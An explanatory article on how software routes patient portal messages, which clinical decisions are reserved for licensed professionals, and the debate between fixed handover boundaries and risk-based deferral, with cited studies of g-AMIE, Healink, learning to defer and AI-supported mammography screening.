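# Which clinical decisions software may make: automated routing, licensed professionals and the human in the loop

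## How software sorts patients' requests, and which decisions are reserved for clinicians

Automated routing in health care uses software to read a patient's request, estimate what the person wants and send the request to a queue, a program or a member of staff. Clinics, telehealth companies and health plans use it mostly for written messages that patients send through portals, the websites and apps attached to their medical records. Some messages ask only for a new appointment time, while others require a reserved decision, one that law or professional rules allow only a licensed professional to make, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. Physicians, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether software may ever make such a decision or must always pass it to a clinician, however certain its estimate is.

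Health systems are interested in sorting software because they receive so many messages. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large health system, built a message sorter into its medical record in May 2022. Liu, Kaercher and colleagues (2024), in *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*, counted 4.7 million messages there in five months of 2023. The software labelled messages by content. A regional team of medical assistants, telephone staff, pharmacists and physicians resolved 32% of the messages it evaluated before they reached the patient's own physician.

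### One message, from text to action

Suppose a patient writes, "The new tablets make me dizzy. Can I skip tonight's dose, and can you move my Thursday visit?" Moving the visit is administrative. Skipping the dose would change the patient's treatment, which is a decision reserved for clinicians. The dizziness is a symptom, and someone has to judge how urgent it is.

The text goes first to an intent classifier, a model that assigns a request to one of several categories, usually with a score for each. Most such models learn from earlier messages that people have labelled. They compute a raw score for every category and then convert the raw scores into percentages, and the method of conversion matters a good deal. A single-label classifier assumes that each message belongs in exactly one category. It typically raises the constant *e* to the power of each raw score and divides by the total over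 all categories, so the percentages must add up to 100 and the categories compete. A multi-label classifier treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question and converts each raw score *z* on its own, as 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). With made-up raw scores for the dizzy patient's message, the two methods give these results:

| Category | Raw score | Single-label | Multi-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a visit | 4.0 | 69% | 98% |
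| Medication question | 2.9 | 23% | 95% |
| Report a symptom | 1.9 | 8% | 87% |
| Billing | −2.0 | under 1% | 12% |

The router, the part of the system that acts on these scores, compares them with a threshold. It acts on a category that scores above the threshold and does something else with one that scores below it, such as putting the message in a general queue for staff. Suppose the threshold is 60%. Under the single-label method, only "change a visit" passes. The router sends the message to a scheduling program, which offers Friday morning. The patient accepts, and the system closes the request. Nobody has answered the question about tonight's dose, and the appointment at which someone might have asked about the dizziness is now a day later. Under the multi-label method, three categories pass, and the router can send the request to change the visit to the scheduling program and the rest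 to a nurse.

Raising the threshold to 70% would send this message to staff, but it would not fix the fault. If the patient had written two more sentences about Thursday, the score for "change a visit" might have reached 90%, and the message would still have contained the dose question.

Messages with more than one request are common. At Kaiser Permanente, Liu and colleagues found that 29% of messages had two or more labels, and about 148,000 had both a medication label and a label for possible emergencies. Messages also got a label for having an attached file, so the share with two separate requests is presumably smaller than 29%. Liu and colleagues nevertheless listed messages with several topics among the problems the program did not yet handle well.

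### What the score means

This kind of classifier is probabilistic. Its score estimates how often messages like the one it is scoring belong in a category, so it can be sound on average and still wrong for a particular patient. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the messages it scores at 90% belong in the chosen category. Engineers check this against labels that people assigned. If those people also had to choose one label per message, and chose "change a visit" for the dizzy patient, the classifier counts as right for choosing the same label, and its calibration looks fine.

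The score also applies only to the category. A 95% score for "medication question" means the patient is very probably asking about a medicine. It doesn't measure whether skipping a dose is safe.

A model can produce plausible probabilities even when it is not working. Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, audited an urgency classifier for messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. A copy of the model that lacked its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units the model can process, loaded without an error. It then gave the same prediction for every input, based on how common each category had been in training, with probabilities that looked normal. With the tokenizer in place, a single typing error changed the predicted urgency of 21% of inputs. This was one developer's test model, trained on template-generated sentences and never used with patients, so the 21% does not estimate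 the rate in a working clinic. The missing tokenizer is the more general warning, because nothing in the output revealed the fault.

### Three ways to build a router

The oldest routers use keyword rules. *Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a wound-care system that sorts clinicians' questions this way. A question with a patient number takes a clinical route, and one without a patient number goes to a statistics program if it contains words such as "average" or "how many". Rules are easy to inspect, and the same words always take the same route. But the dizzy patient's route would depend on whether the rule for "dizzy" or the rule for "visit" came first. Overall accuracy can also hide how badly rules do. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question-answering over hospital records, a keyword classifier was right only 20% of the time on questions that needed a special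 route. Its overall accuracy was 68% because the total included questions for which the default route was correct.

Trained classifiers learn their own cues from labelled examples. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Sorting patient messages automatically* (2017) compared them with keyword rules on 3,253 portal messages and found that the trained classifiers performed much better. Their average peak accuracy was 88% on four broad categories: informational, medical, logistical and social.

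Language-model routers take written instructions instead, with or without extra training. The model writes out a category but may not give a score to compare with a threshold. It also picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same message can differ unless engineers turn that randomness off. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) turned it off when using a model to assign each of 1,192 patient messages exactly one of eight intents.

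Whether software identifies every request in a message depends partly on its instructions. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark each message as urgent or not, then as belonging to one category or several, and then to list every category that applied. The categories included "Appointment" and "Prescription Question", so the dizzy patient's message should be listed under both. After extra training, the model classified 97.8% of messages correctly, but the study had only 280 messages, all from one Illinois health system, for both training and testing.

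Stanford Health Care's 2023 pilot used a coarser scheme. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model sorted each message into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork), which determined the instructions a second model followed to draft a reply. No category covered appointments. The lost detail mattered less there because a clinician could see the whole message and chose whether to use the draft. On average, clinicians used the draft for 20% of the replies that had one.

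Many designs mix the methods. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Healink, a follow-up system for discharged patients that uses a model to sort messages but adds hard-coded triggers for emergencies such as chest pain, severe bleeding and suicidal thoughts. A trigger sends the patient straight to a human clinician, whatever the model's confidence. The paper's examples do not include dizziness after new tablets, and a router's design matters most for in-between cases like that.

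### What a license reserves

In the United States, each state licenses its own health professionals. A license comes with a scope of practice, the acts that members of the profession may perform. New York's law, reproduced in the New York State Education Department's *Article 131*, defines the practice of medicine as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing" for any human disease, pain, injury or physical condition, and bars anyone without a license or other authority from practising it.

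Getting a medical license takes years. *About Physician Licensure*, from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), lists the requirements as a medical degree, at least one year of supervised training after it, and a multi-part national examination. State boards also ask about health, criminal convictions and past malpractice settlements. Physicians renew the license every year or two, and nearly all states require proof of continuing education. Some states also require malpractice insurance, and elsewhere hospitals and health plans commonly do. Boards investigate complaints and discipline the physicians they license. Licensing therefore ties a decision to a person whom a board can question and, if necessary, remove from practice.

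The dizzy patient shows why states reserve changes of treatment for clinicians. If the tablets lower blood pressure, dizziness may mean that the dose is too high, and taking another tonight could lead to a fall. If they prevent seizures, skipping a dose could bring on a seizure. The message doesn't include the drug, the dose, how bad the dizziness is or what else the patient takes, so someone has to notice what is missing and ask. Some software tries to flag incomplete messages. One system in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) rates a message's urgency, lists risk factors and marks whether the message has enough information to act on, then leaves the decision to a person.

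*Secure Patient Messaging in Ophthalmology* lists refills alongside scheduling and insurance checks as simple, frequent requests that clinics could automate. Many refills are routine, but each one depends on a judgment that the patient should keep taking the drug.

Of the decisions reserved for clinicians, judging urgency is the one that a person or program sorting requests is most likely to make without anyone having planned it. Health Plan of San Joaquin's *Provider Education* (2021), a notice to clinics in California, gives the example of a patient with a fever: a receptionist may ask about the fever but may not judge whether the patient needs prompt attention. According to slides from the Medical Board of California (2020), medical assistants likewise may not diagnose, interpret test results or determine that a patient needs a test. Yet medical assistants or care coordinators are typically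 the first to review patients' messages, according to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*. Sorting those messages probably requires some view of what can wait. Software has the same problem. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026), models gave each inquiry one of four labels: self-care, schedule a visit, urgent clinician review or emergency referral. The paper presents the task as routing, not diagnosis, but labeling an inquiry "self-care" amounts to judging that the patient needs no clinician.

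### Delegation among people

Nurses and pharmacists may make some reserved decisions without waiting for a physician. Registered nurses in California may assess callers by telephone and send them to an emergency room or advise them to stay at home. They may also follow a written protocol to recommend a specific treatment or issue a predetermined prescription, according to the California Board of Registered Nursing's *RN Tele-Nursing and Telephone Triage* (2001). Physicians can write standing orders, which cover any patient who meets stated conditions. New York allows nurses to follow standing orders for listed tasks that include giving vaccines, testing for HIV and treating suspected opioid overdoses, and allows pharmacists to follow them when giving certain vaccines.

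Under a protocol or standing order, a physician decides in advance what to do for a class of patients, and another licensed professional judges whether a particular patient belongs to that class. For example, a clinic's protocol might let a nurse tell patients on a certain blood-pressure drug to skip one dose if their reading is below a set figure. The written part of such a protocol resembles a computer program. Much of the disagreement about software concerns the judgment left to the nurse, who would set the protocol aside on hearing a caller slur words.

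Keeping a clinician involved introduces the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it (an error of omission). A nurse makes an error of commission by accepting a mistaken "not urgent" label on the dizzy patient's message, and an error of omission by looking no further than the visit request that the software forwarded.

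A human in the loop is a person who must approve or make a decision before it takes effect. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, several experts answer the question of whether one is always needed. Their answers concern mental health care, but three are close to the three main positions on clinical software in general. Supporters of a fixed boundary think software should hand every reserved decision to a licensed clinician, regardless of the software's confidence. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman goes further and always wants a human in the loop. Others would let the handover depend on the task, its measured risk and how reliably the software performs it, which is roughly the psychiatrist Daniel Barron's view. A third group, including the law professor Hank Greely, would let software act alone even on some reserved decisions, once its promoters have proved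 that patients do at least as well without a human in the loop.

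## The case for a fixed boundary drawn by the kind of decision

Supporters of a fixed boundary consider the kind of decision before the software's confidence score. Under their rule, software may move an appointment but must pass a change of dose to a clinician, even when its confidence is 99.9%. They argue that high confidence does not give software the authority to decide, just as a medical student who is nearly always right about doses still may not prescribe.

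An intent classifier only estimates what a message is about. A model that predicts outcomes could give a 99.9% probability that skipping tonight's tablet won't harm the dizzy patient. That estimate is relevant to the decision, but supporters of the boundary would still refer the case to a licensed professional. So they need a reason that holds even if the software is accurate.

### The argument from accountability

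Their main reason is accountability. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A reserved decision needs a person who answers for it, someone whom the patient can question, a licensing board can discipline and a court can hold liable.
2. A classifier is not such a person. It has no license to lose and no money to pay damages, and nobody stands behind any explanation it generates.
3. A score states how often similar cases turn out one way. However high it is, it does not settle what this patient is owed, and it makes nobody answerable for the decision.
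4. Therefore software should pass every reserved decision to a licensed person, whatever the score.

The conclusion seems to follow, so a critic has to reject a premise. The obvious reply to the second is that a patient can sue the company that sells the software. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of US physicians, itself wants developers of autonomous clinical systems to accept liability for failures and carry insurance. If a company's promise to pay were enough, a system with no clinician in it could go a long way towards satisfying the first premise. (How courts would divide the blame is a separate matter.)

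Defenders of a fixed boundary therefore need a stronger first premise, that the person who answers for a decision must have considered the patient's case. A company can account for its product's performance over a million messages, but it usually can't explain why a particular patient on a particular drug should have skipped that night's tablet, because nobody there considered the question.

The stronger premise fits the way physicians already delegate. A physician who writes a standing order may never meet the patient, but a nurse or pharmacist whom a board can discipline still considers the case. If a classifier replaces the nurse or pharmacist, the physician's rule still applies, but no licensed person considers the case.

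To illustrate the third premise, suppose a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 patients the same 99.9% score for "safe to skip". About one of them is in danger, and the score doesn't distinguish that patient from the others. A clinician who asks what the tablets are for might find that patient, but might also make mistakes with some of the other 999. The argument doesn't rule this out. It concerns who owes the patient an answer, and it gives no evidence that patients come to less harm under a fixed boundary. Someone who cares only about outcomes can accept all its claims about licenses and still reject the first premise.

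Some physicians also defend a fixed boundary as a way to protect their relationship with patients. In the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, Philip Bernard, who chairs the association's committee on health technology and AI, warns that letting autonomous software replace physicians' decisions would lead to "the breakdown of the patient-physician relationship". This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate and fully insured system. It is weaker where there is little relationship to protect, as when a stranger at a telehealth company handles a single request.

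### What professional bodies say

The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, comes closest to the strict view. Its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) sets out a "physician-in-the-loop" principle, under which a licensed physician "must review and retain final authority over all AI outputs" before they affect a patient's care. Because the rule covers all outputs, those above a confidence threshold would still need review. But the preamble accepts that AI may perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently, under human accountability. The statement doesn't list these tasks, so a clinic could take them to mean scheduling, and a software company prescription renewals.

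The American Medical Association's general policy is looser. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026) reprints it: "With few exceptions, there generally should be a qualified human in the loop" for medical decisions. A qualified human is a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. Under the same policy, oversight is proportionate to the possible harm, and the physician is involved earlier as that harm grows, so the policy combines a fixed boundary with a rule about risk. The 2026 document is itself a stricter resolution, proposed within the AMA's section for private practice physicians. It calls for model legislation to stop AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and to keep the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers".

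In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted new policies on AI. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* says they establish that AI should be an assistive tool and not "an autonomous decision-maker". They also oppose using autonomous systems in place of physician review when health plans decide what to cover. But the delegates also told the AMA to seek laws on autonomous tools for diagnosis, prescriptions and care management, according to *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026). Those laws would require, among other things, that the tools "be used at the direction of the treating physician" and have auditable data on safety. Direction need not mean approval of each case, since a physician could direct a program to renew every stable blood-pressure prescription without seeing any of the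 renewals.

The AMA's framework for agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, followed in October 2026. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reported for Becker's Hospital Review that under the framework AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. This implies that software might one day obtain that authority, which is closer to the rival positions. A strict supporter of the boundary would answer that evidence of accuracy can't confer authority.

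The American Nurses Association applies the accountability premise to nurses in *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, which cites the profession's code of ethics. The code holds nurses accountable for their decisions and describes technologies as "adjunct to, not replacements for, the nurse's knowledge and skill". A panel of nursing leaders that the American Nurses Association (2026) convened listed unclear accountability among the risks of AI, along with the erosion of judgment through overreliance on it. A nurse could be held accountable for a decision that software had largely shaped.

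These bodies differ on who should receive a handover. California lets registered nurses assess callers by telephone, so a router there could lawfully send the dizzy patient's message to a triage nurse. That nurse would not meet the AMA's definition of a qualified human, which covers only physicians. The accountability argument supports a broader definition, because nurses also hold licenses and answer to a board. Under that definition, the message should go to anyone whose license covers the decision.

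### Building the boundary into software

An engineer could enforce the boundary with a list of permitted actions, so that the software may do only what is on the list and everything else goes to a person. A list of forbidden actions, such as diagnosing or changing a dose, fails whenever a patient asks for something its writer didn't foresee. The program that handles the dizzy patient's visit might be permitted only to show free times, book one and send a confirmation. It would have no command for giving advice about a dose, so it couldn't give any even if it badly misread a message.

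*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) describes a Korean system that works partly this way. Its router, called an orchestrator, can send one question about checkup results to several programs at once. A language model picks intents from a list of 29, and a fixed table connects each intent to a program. The software deletes any intent that is not on the list, so the model can choose the wrong route but can't create a new one.

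Healink, the Chinese follow-up system for discharged patients, applies the same idea to drugs. After its model drafts a reply, a filter compares every statement about medication with the patient's prescription record and blocks any reply that mentions a drug the patient has not been prescribed. Guan and colleagues put this check outside the model rather than rely on written instructions alone, which they argue a model may misinterpret or override in favor of some other instruction.

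Healink's first component, the Safety Router, has four routes:

- A life-threatening problem goes straight to a human clinician.
- An appointment or billing request goes to a non-clinical handler.
- A routine follow-up question goes to the AI that writes answers.
- An empty, irrelevant or malicious message ends the session.

The system escalates to a person when a hard-coded emergency trigger fires, and also when a model takes too long to respond.

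However, Healink draws its line around emergencies rather than around reserved decisions, as a fixed boundary would. In one of the paper's sample questions, a patient feels dizzy after taking a new medicine and seems to have low blood pressure. Healink splits this into questions about side effects, low blood pressure and taking the medicine as prescribed, and looks for evidence on each. A rule stops the system from suggesting a change of treatment, but the method as described doesn't require a clinician to approve the answer before the patient reads it.

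Another of Healink's checks conflicts with a fixed boundary. The software ends the session if the patient's symptoms don't fit the known diagnosis, or if the patient names a drug that is missing from the record. This guards against mixing up two patients and against answering implausible questions. But a symptom that doesn't fit may be a sign of a new illness, and the patient may have bought the missing drug without a prescription. Under a fixed boundary, both cases would go to a clinician.

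Guan and colleagues tested Healink's answers on 400 real follow-up questions and measured the effect of removing its memory and retrieval components. They reported no separate test of the Safety Router, so the study doesn't show how many emergencies the router would catch.

Messages with several requests also need a rule that a reserved intent overrides the others. In the Korean system, three refusal intents take precedence over almost everything else: requests for personal data, attempts to probe the system, and out-of-scope requests such as asking which medicine to take. A second rule adds an intent the model missed if the message's wording clearly supports it, but never removes one the model found.

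Kim and colleagues tested the orchestrator on 120 questions that each combined several requests. It chose exactly the right set of programs for 113 of them, while a version limited to one intent per question ran only a third of the programs needed. But better routing did not make the answers clearly safer. The main AI judge found critical failures in 16 of the orchestrator's answers and 18 of the simpler version's. None of the questions required a refusal, so the study did not test the override.

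A refusal also does not pass the question to a clinician. A user who asks about a blood-pressure trend and which medicine to take may receive only a refusal, because the system gives no other response alongside one. No licensed professional sees either question. To support a fixed boundary, the intent that triggers the refusal would instead have to send the whole message to a clinician.

The rule that only adds intents is a better pattern to follow. For handovers, it means that a router may add human attention but never remove it. The clinician receives every request that either the fixed rules or the model sends, and the model can't cancel a rule. Suppose the rules and the model each miss 10% of reserved requests. If their misses are independent, only 1% of those requests will get past both. If they fail on the same messages, perhaps those with misspellings or indirect wording, 10% will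 still get through. The drawback is more false alarms, since the clinician gets those from both.

This design still uses confidence scores, but only to add human review. A low score can send an apparently administrative message to staff, but reserved requests go to a clinician however high the score.

### Guardrailed AMIE: taking a history without giving advice

Google has tested a much more capable system under a similar boundary. AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a research chatbot that interviews patients and works out possible diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrailed version, g-AMIE, that may not tell patients any individual diagnosis or recommendation, including recommendations about treatment, tests, referrals and lifestyle changes.

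Three programs share the work, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The first interviews the patient, taking a history, forming a list of possible diagnoses and asking questions that help to tell them apart. Then it summarizes what the patient has said, invites corrections and explains that a physician will receive the transcript. It stops testing diagnoses when its confidence is high or it reaches a limit on the number of turns, but its confidence never affects whether the patient hears the diagnosis.

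The second program checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice, making up to three attempts per turn. Vedadi and colleagues added it because worried patients press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. The third program writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

A supervising physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message on one screen after the interview, so nobody has to supervise it live. The physician can edit the note and the draft, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

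In the trial, actors played each of 60 scripted cases three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE. More experienced physicians then supervised every case without knowing who or what had conducted the interview, and a separate group of physicians graded the results.

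| Result | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews rated free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Interviews that definitely contained advice | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |

An AI grader, not a physician, scored the diagnoses. The comparison also probably underestimates the clinicians, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Physicians rarely take a history while hiding what they think, and those in the study had no training for the task. Most important for a fixed boundary, the software kept to the ban about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did, while still asking useful questions. It covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners listed for each case, compared with 40.0%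 and 51.7% for the two human groups.

The supervision worked less well. Graders approved of the supervising physician's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases, though that was still more than in either human group. The physicians' edits did not improve the quality of the diagnosis in 93.3% of the g-AMIE cases and made it worse in 21.7%. However, supervising physicians consistently corrected details that the software had made up. Such corrections can matter, since one g-AMIE note did not account for pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely.

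Even when a physician's edits are disappointing, review still makes a physician answerable for the decision. But if review rarely improves the diagnosis, accountability has to be the main reason for it. The supervising physicians also complained that the screen let them only send a message or request a follow-up. They wanted more ways to contact the patient directly or escalate the case.

### A fixed rule still needs a classifier

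Critics point out that a rule sending every dosing question to a clinician works only if those questions are recognized. A classifier usually does this, so applying the boundary depends on the kind of fallible software it was meant to restrain. The guardrail in g-AMIE, for example, is a language model with written instructions.

People don't always agree on the boundary either. Vedadi and colleagues had three raters mark individual advice in 100 earlier AMIE conversations (1,309 turns), and the raters agreed 80% of the time. In the trial, g-AMIE told one patient that a more detailed log of blood-pressure readings would be helpful, which could be a request for information or a recommendation fitted to the patient. A single rater judged whether each interview kept to the ban, so the reported 90.0% might have been lower with a stricter rater.

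The objection is correct about recognition, but it leaves out the limits on what the software can do after a mistake. If the dizzy patient's whole message goes to a scheduling program that can only book visits, the patient gets no dangerous advice, but also no answer, which can be dangerous too. Restricting what the software can do largely prevents harm from bad advice but does nothing to prevent harm from an unanswered message.

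Designers can reduce the second kind by leaving "close the request" off the list of permitted actions whenever part of a message remains unanswered. The scheduling program would then move the visit and leave the message open for staff. Unless a person reads every message, the software still has to detect that something is unanswered. Designers need to measure how often routers miss such requests, and a fixed boundary can't guarantee a rate of zero. It can, however, leave the software without any command for making a reserved decision, so that the software can't make one even when its score is high.

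### Handing over too much

The other common objection is that clinicians can't keep up. The physicians who answered follow-up questions in the Healink study handled 40 to 60 of them per shift. Other physicians, grading the replies blind, gave theirs an average of 4.33 out of 6 and those of the best version of Healink 4.93. Most of the gap was in completeness, and Guan and colleagues attribute the physicians' less complete replies to lack of time. Sending the same physicians more questions would presumably make their replies even shorter.

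A heavy workload can also turn review into a formality. The American Medical Association's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024) cites reporting by ProPublica that the insurer Cigna used automated tools to deny 300,000 claims in two months, with an average of 1.2 seconds of review per claim. A signature given in about a second technically complies with a handover rule, but it doesn't meet the stronger version of the first premise, which requires someone to have considered the case.

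Supporters can reply that the boundary leaves much to software. Administrative requests never need a clinician, and software can prepare the cases that do. In Google's trial, supervising a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician with time for 30 consultations could supervise about 50 cases. The timing of supervision is also flexible. Vedadi and colleagues contrast their design with Mo, a chat assistant from the telehealth company Alan, whose physicians must rate every reply within 15 minutes.

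Clinics can also have nurses and pharmacists make the decisions that their licenses, protocols and standing orders cover, but only if they count as qualified to receive those decisions, and under the AMA's definition they do not. Even then, the number of handovers grows with the number of patients, and the limit of 50 cases per physician remains. If nobody gets to the dizzy patient's message before bedtime, the patient has to decide alone whether to take the tablet.

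## The case for handing over by measured risk and confidence

A clinician's review takes time and money, and a patient can come to harm while waiting for it. Opponents of a fixed boundary therefore count the harm from handing a case over as well as the harm from keeping it. They think software should keep the cases it handles safely and hand over the rest, whatever the kind of decision. In their view, the kind of decision matters only because some mistakes do more damage than others, so they would assess moving a visit and skipping a dose in the same way, using different estimates of risk.

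### Working out when to act alone

The calculation goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could name a character or reject it as too unclear, and Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for choosing. If a rejection is always *c* times as bad as an error, with *c* below 1, the machine should name the character only when its probability of being right is above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of *c* = 0.2, for which that probability must be above 80%.

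A fixed cost of rejection leaves out what happens next. In a clinic, a person then decides the case and may get it wrong. The calculation therefore needs four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the software's action is right
- *C*, the cost of a wrong action
- *r*, the cost of a review, including the delay
- *e*, the probability that the reviewer decides wrongly

If the software acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it hands the case over, the clinic pays *r* every time, and the reviewer's own mistakes add *eC* on average. So the software should act alone only if

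(1 − *p*)*C* < *r* + *eC*

Dividing both sides by *C* and rearranging gives

*p* > 1 − *e* − *r*/*C*

Suppose a wrong action costs 1,000 units and a review costs 5. If the reviewer is perfect, the threshold is 1 − 0 − 0.005, or 99.5%. If the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time, the threshold falls to 97.5%. Real reviewers' error rates have to be measured. The table keeps the cost of a review at 5 and varies the cost of a wrong action.

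| Cost of a wrong action | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Threshold, reviewer wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 48% |
| 100 | 95% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 97.995% |

A visit booked for the wrong time might belong in the top row, where software may act on little more than a guess. Further down the table, the threshold approaches 100% with a perfect reviewer but levels off at 98% with a fallible one. So however serious the decision, the software only has to be about as reliable as the clinician who would otherwise make it. A supporter of the fixed boundary can't accept that conclusion, and can't avoid it by making *C* larger.

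The two views differ widely on the 1,000 patients whom a model scored at 99.9% for "safe to skip". With *C* at 1,000, letting the software answer all of them leads to a loss of about 1,000 units, all from the one patient in danger. With perfect reviewers, nobody would be harmed, but the review itself would account for a loss of 5,000. Reviewers who are wrong 2% of the time would make about 20 wrong decisions, raising the loss to 25,000. That last total overstates the harm from clinicians' mistakes, since many would be needless caution, which usually does less damage than a dangerous "yes". But even if each mistake did a tenth of the damage, the loss with review would still be 7,000.

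In this calculation, *p* is the probability that a particular answer, such as "skip tonight's dose", is right for this patient. An intent classifier estimates only what the message is about, so a clinic that applied the threshold to its score would be using the wrong number. To estimate *p*, the clinic needs a second model, trained on what clinicians decided and how patients fared.

### Learning where the clinician does better

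A single value of *e* is also too crude, because clinicians are better at some cases than at others. Learning-to-defer methods use past decisions to estimate how clinicians' performance varies between cases. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes these methods from systems that merely abstain, because engineers who use learning to defer usually model the performance of the human expert who takes over.

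Mozannar and Sontag (2020) worked out an influential version of this approach in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Each training record contains the case, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The system uses these records to learn a classifier, which can answer, and a rejector, which chooses between the classifier and the expert. When all mistakes are equally serious and review is free, the best rejector defers to the expert whenever the classifier's top answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. Adding a cost for review gives the inequality above.

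The training method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. If *q* is the probability the model assigns to an answer, the penalty for each record is

−log *q*(correct answer) − *s* · log *q*(defer)

where *s* is 1 if the expert got that record right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, the model can reduce its penalty only by finding the correct answer itself. When the expert was right, deferring reduces the penalty too. Engineers can also give the first term less weight on records the expert got right, which pushes the model to concentrate on cases where people go wrong. If a clinic's nurses judged dizziness well but often missed interactions between drugs, the model would put its effort into interactions and hand over the dizziness.

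Mozannar and Sontag tested this mostly with simulated experts. In one experiment on everyday photographs, the simulated expert, built from crowdworkers' labels, was right 95.2% of the time, and the combined system was right 96.3% of the time. The system also learned which pictures to classify without the expert, handling about half of them that way and getting 99.2% of those right.

In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag tested systems for detecting hateful or offensive tweets. They measured unfairness as how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone, 3 for a simulated expert, and 45 for an older method that lets the more confident of the two decide. Their own method did not do significantly better than the older one. A clinic could therefore choose sensibly between software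 and staff, case by case, and still treat one group of patients worse than either would alone.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) later tested the method on real clinicians' readings, using 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer did no better. Adding a third option, handing the case to a radiologist together with the AI's reading, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to radiologists.

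A router given only the condition in question, one of 14, did as well as any that also used the X-ray or the AI's output. On this small dataset, the rule for handing over was in effect a list of categories, based on measured accuracy rather than licensing law. On two larger datasets, where Sun and colleagues had to simulate the AI-assisted readings, the best routers did use the image and the AI's output. The study also pooled the radiologists into one average reader and counted a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, which no clinic would do.

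### Risk scores in breast screening

Breast screening has produced the largest tests of routing by score. The task is narrow, and later diagnoses reveal many of the mistakes.

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) presented with Google Research, was an early attempt at this kind of handover. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, describes how it chooses between an AI's reading of a scan and a clinician's. On stored mammograms from the United Kingdom, it produced 25% fewer false positives than two radiologists with a third to settle disagreements, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it improved results for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, no rule based on the AI's confidence score could have helped much. Google DeepMind called the settings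 "hypothetical", since no patient's care depended on CoDoC's choices.

In MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's public screening program, software affected patients' care by determining how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every Swedish mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

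*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 with standard reading. That difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end was just inside the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% with standard reading, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups got a correct all-clear. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on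 cancer screening*.

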